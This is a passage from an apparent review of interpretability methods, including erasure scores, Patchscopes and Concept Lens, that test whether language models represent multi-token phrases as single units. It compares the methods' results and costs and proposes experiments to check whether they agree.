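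The researchers ran two tests of whether the vectors represent whole phrases. In the first, they split 500 single-token words in two (for example, "airport" into "air" and "port") and matched the resulting vectors to the original words. Accuracy was at least 98.0%, while methods based only on the fragments reached at most 66.8%.

The second test used 37 pairs of phrases that share a first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". A pair counted as correct only if each prompt favoured its own phrase over the other. Concept Lens succeeded on 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. A method that used only the first token could never succeed, because it gives both phrases the same vector. But in Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the vectors of each phrase's tokens succeeded on 18 pairs, compared with 22 for Concept Lens. For that model, the test is weak evidence that the Concept Lens vector contains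 more than the vectors of the phrase's tokens.

In a stronger, causal test, the researchers removed the vector for one phrase while the model processed its prompt and added the vector for another. They counted a replacement as clean if the new phrase's answer entered the model's top ten and the original answer dropped out. Clean replacements occurred in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, compared with at most 1.6% when they added a random vector. Removing the old phrase's vector alone rarely brought up the new answer, so the added vector must have supplied information about the new phrase.

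This shows that a model can use a multi-token phrase through a single vector, but not that it has stored the phrase, because the method can build a vector for any text. In one example, the top result was "contradiction between the statements", which the model could easily have composed rather than stored. A control with unfamiliar phrases would help distinguish stored units from composed ones.

### What each method can find

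The table compares these methods with erasure and with Patchscopes, which Kaplan and colleagues used to regenerate split words. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Candidates needed? | What counts as success | Main result | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure score | Text, hidden states and trained probes | Text divided into scored spans | No | Span is a split word or name | 30.6% precision and 1.6% recall for split words in Llama-2-7b | No |
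| PMI | Word or token counts | Score for each sequence | No | Score above a chosen threshold | List of 800,000 sequences | No |
| Patchscopes | State at the end of a chosen word | Generated text | Yes | All tokens of the word | 77.4% of words in at least one layer | No |
| Entity Lens | State at the end of a name | Generated name | Labelled names for training | Exact wording | Up to 65%, or 93% with the sentence | No test of the whole unit |
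| Word recovery | Text split into characters | Closest vocabulary tokens | Yes, the tokenizer's own tokens | Token among the five closest | 51–97% | Removal and blocked attention |
| Concept Lens | Hidden state and prompt | Ranked phrases | No, but supplying them helps | Right phrase in the top ten | 36.6% or 54.5% | Replacement |

Erasure and PMI are the only methods here that can scan a document without someone choosing positions to test. Erasure can therefore identify candidate units nobody thought to look for, such as "wild type" or "tl;dr". Its main weaknesses are low recall and the lack of a causal test.

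Regeneration has a clearer standard, because it is easy to check whether a model has written out "intermittent" correctly. But researchers chose the words and names in the published tests beforehand, and a high success rate on 10,000 words is not evidence about phrases outside the list.

The methods also differ in how much compute they need to set up for a new model. The erasure score needs six probes per model, for three offsets at two layers, which would take 36 to 48 hours to train on a single RTX A6000. Preparing Concept Lens for a 27-billion-parameter model takes at most about 0.1 hours on an A100, a faster card, if the token-ranking method is already available. Once the probes are trained, the erasure score takes little compute to apply.

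### Testing whether the methods agree

None of the three studies of hidden states compares its results with erasure scores. Two of them, by Yang and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues, cite the 2024 erasure paper only as related work, and the third, by Morand and colleagues, doesn't cite it. The methods have different weaknesses, so if sequences with high erasure scores were also the ones that a model can regenerate, faulty probes would be a less likely explanation for the scores.

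Researchers could quickly check the 1,808 entries that erasure found for Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia by using Patchscopes to see what the model writes from the state at the end of each entry in its original text. The model should reproduce a real unit such as "Czech Republic", but for the fragment "Enn State" it should fail or write "Penn State". The share of entries reproduced intact would measure precision without relying on a list of words and names.

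This check would miss units with low erasure scores, so a full comparison needs items chosen without erasure. These could include words split into several tokens, names, common transparent phrases and sequences cut at random from ordinary text. The items in each group should have similar lengths and equally rare tokens, because both affect the erasure score. Each item should appear in about 20 different contexts where possible, since the score depends partly on the preceding tokens.

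For each item, the researchers would record the average erasure score and whether the model usually regenerates the item. They could then pair every item the model regenerates with every item it fails to regenerate, and count how often the regenerated one has the higher score. Suppose that three regenerated items score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and two failures score 0.20 and 0.05. The regenerated item scores higher in five of the six pairs, or 83%. If the two methods were unrelated, we would expect 50%.

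A high result could still arise because both methods favour common sequences. The researchers would need to estimate how well erasure predicts regeneration once they account for other properties:

log [P / (1 − P)] = a + b·ψ + c·PMI + d·log(frequency) + e·length

Here P is the probability that the model regenerates the item, ψ is its erasure score, and a to e are fitted to the data. If b stayed clearly above zero, the erasure score would provide information about the model that these text statistics miss. If b fell to about zero, counting words would predict regeneration just as well with much less computation.

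Boundaries need a separate test, because a method can detect a name without locating its start. For each item, the researchers could also score the span with one token added or removed at either end. The correct span should usually have the highest erasure score. They could then have the version of Entity Lens that receives the sentence copy the name from the same position, to check whether both methods put the start in the same place.

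Word recovery can find only words that have their own token, so comparing it with the erasure score requires different items. Researchers could artificially split single-token words, calculate the erasure score on the pieces, and compare the results with word recovery and with Busigin and Pinter's early-layer predictor of whether the model will reconstruct the word.
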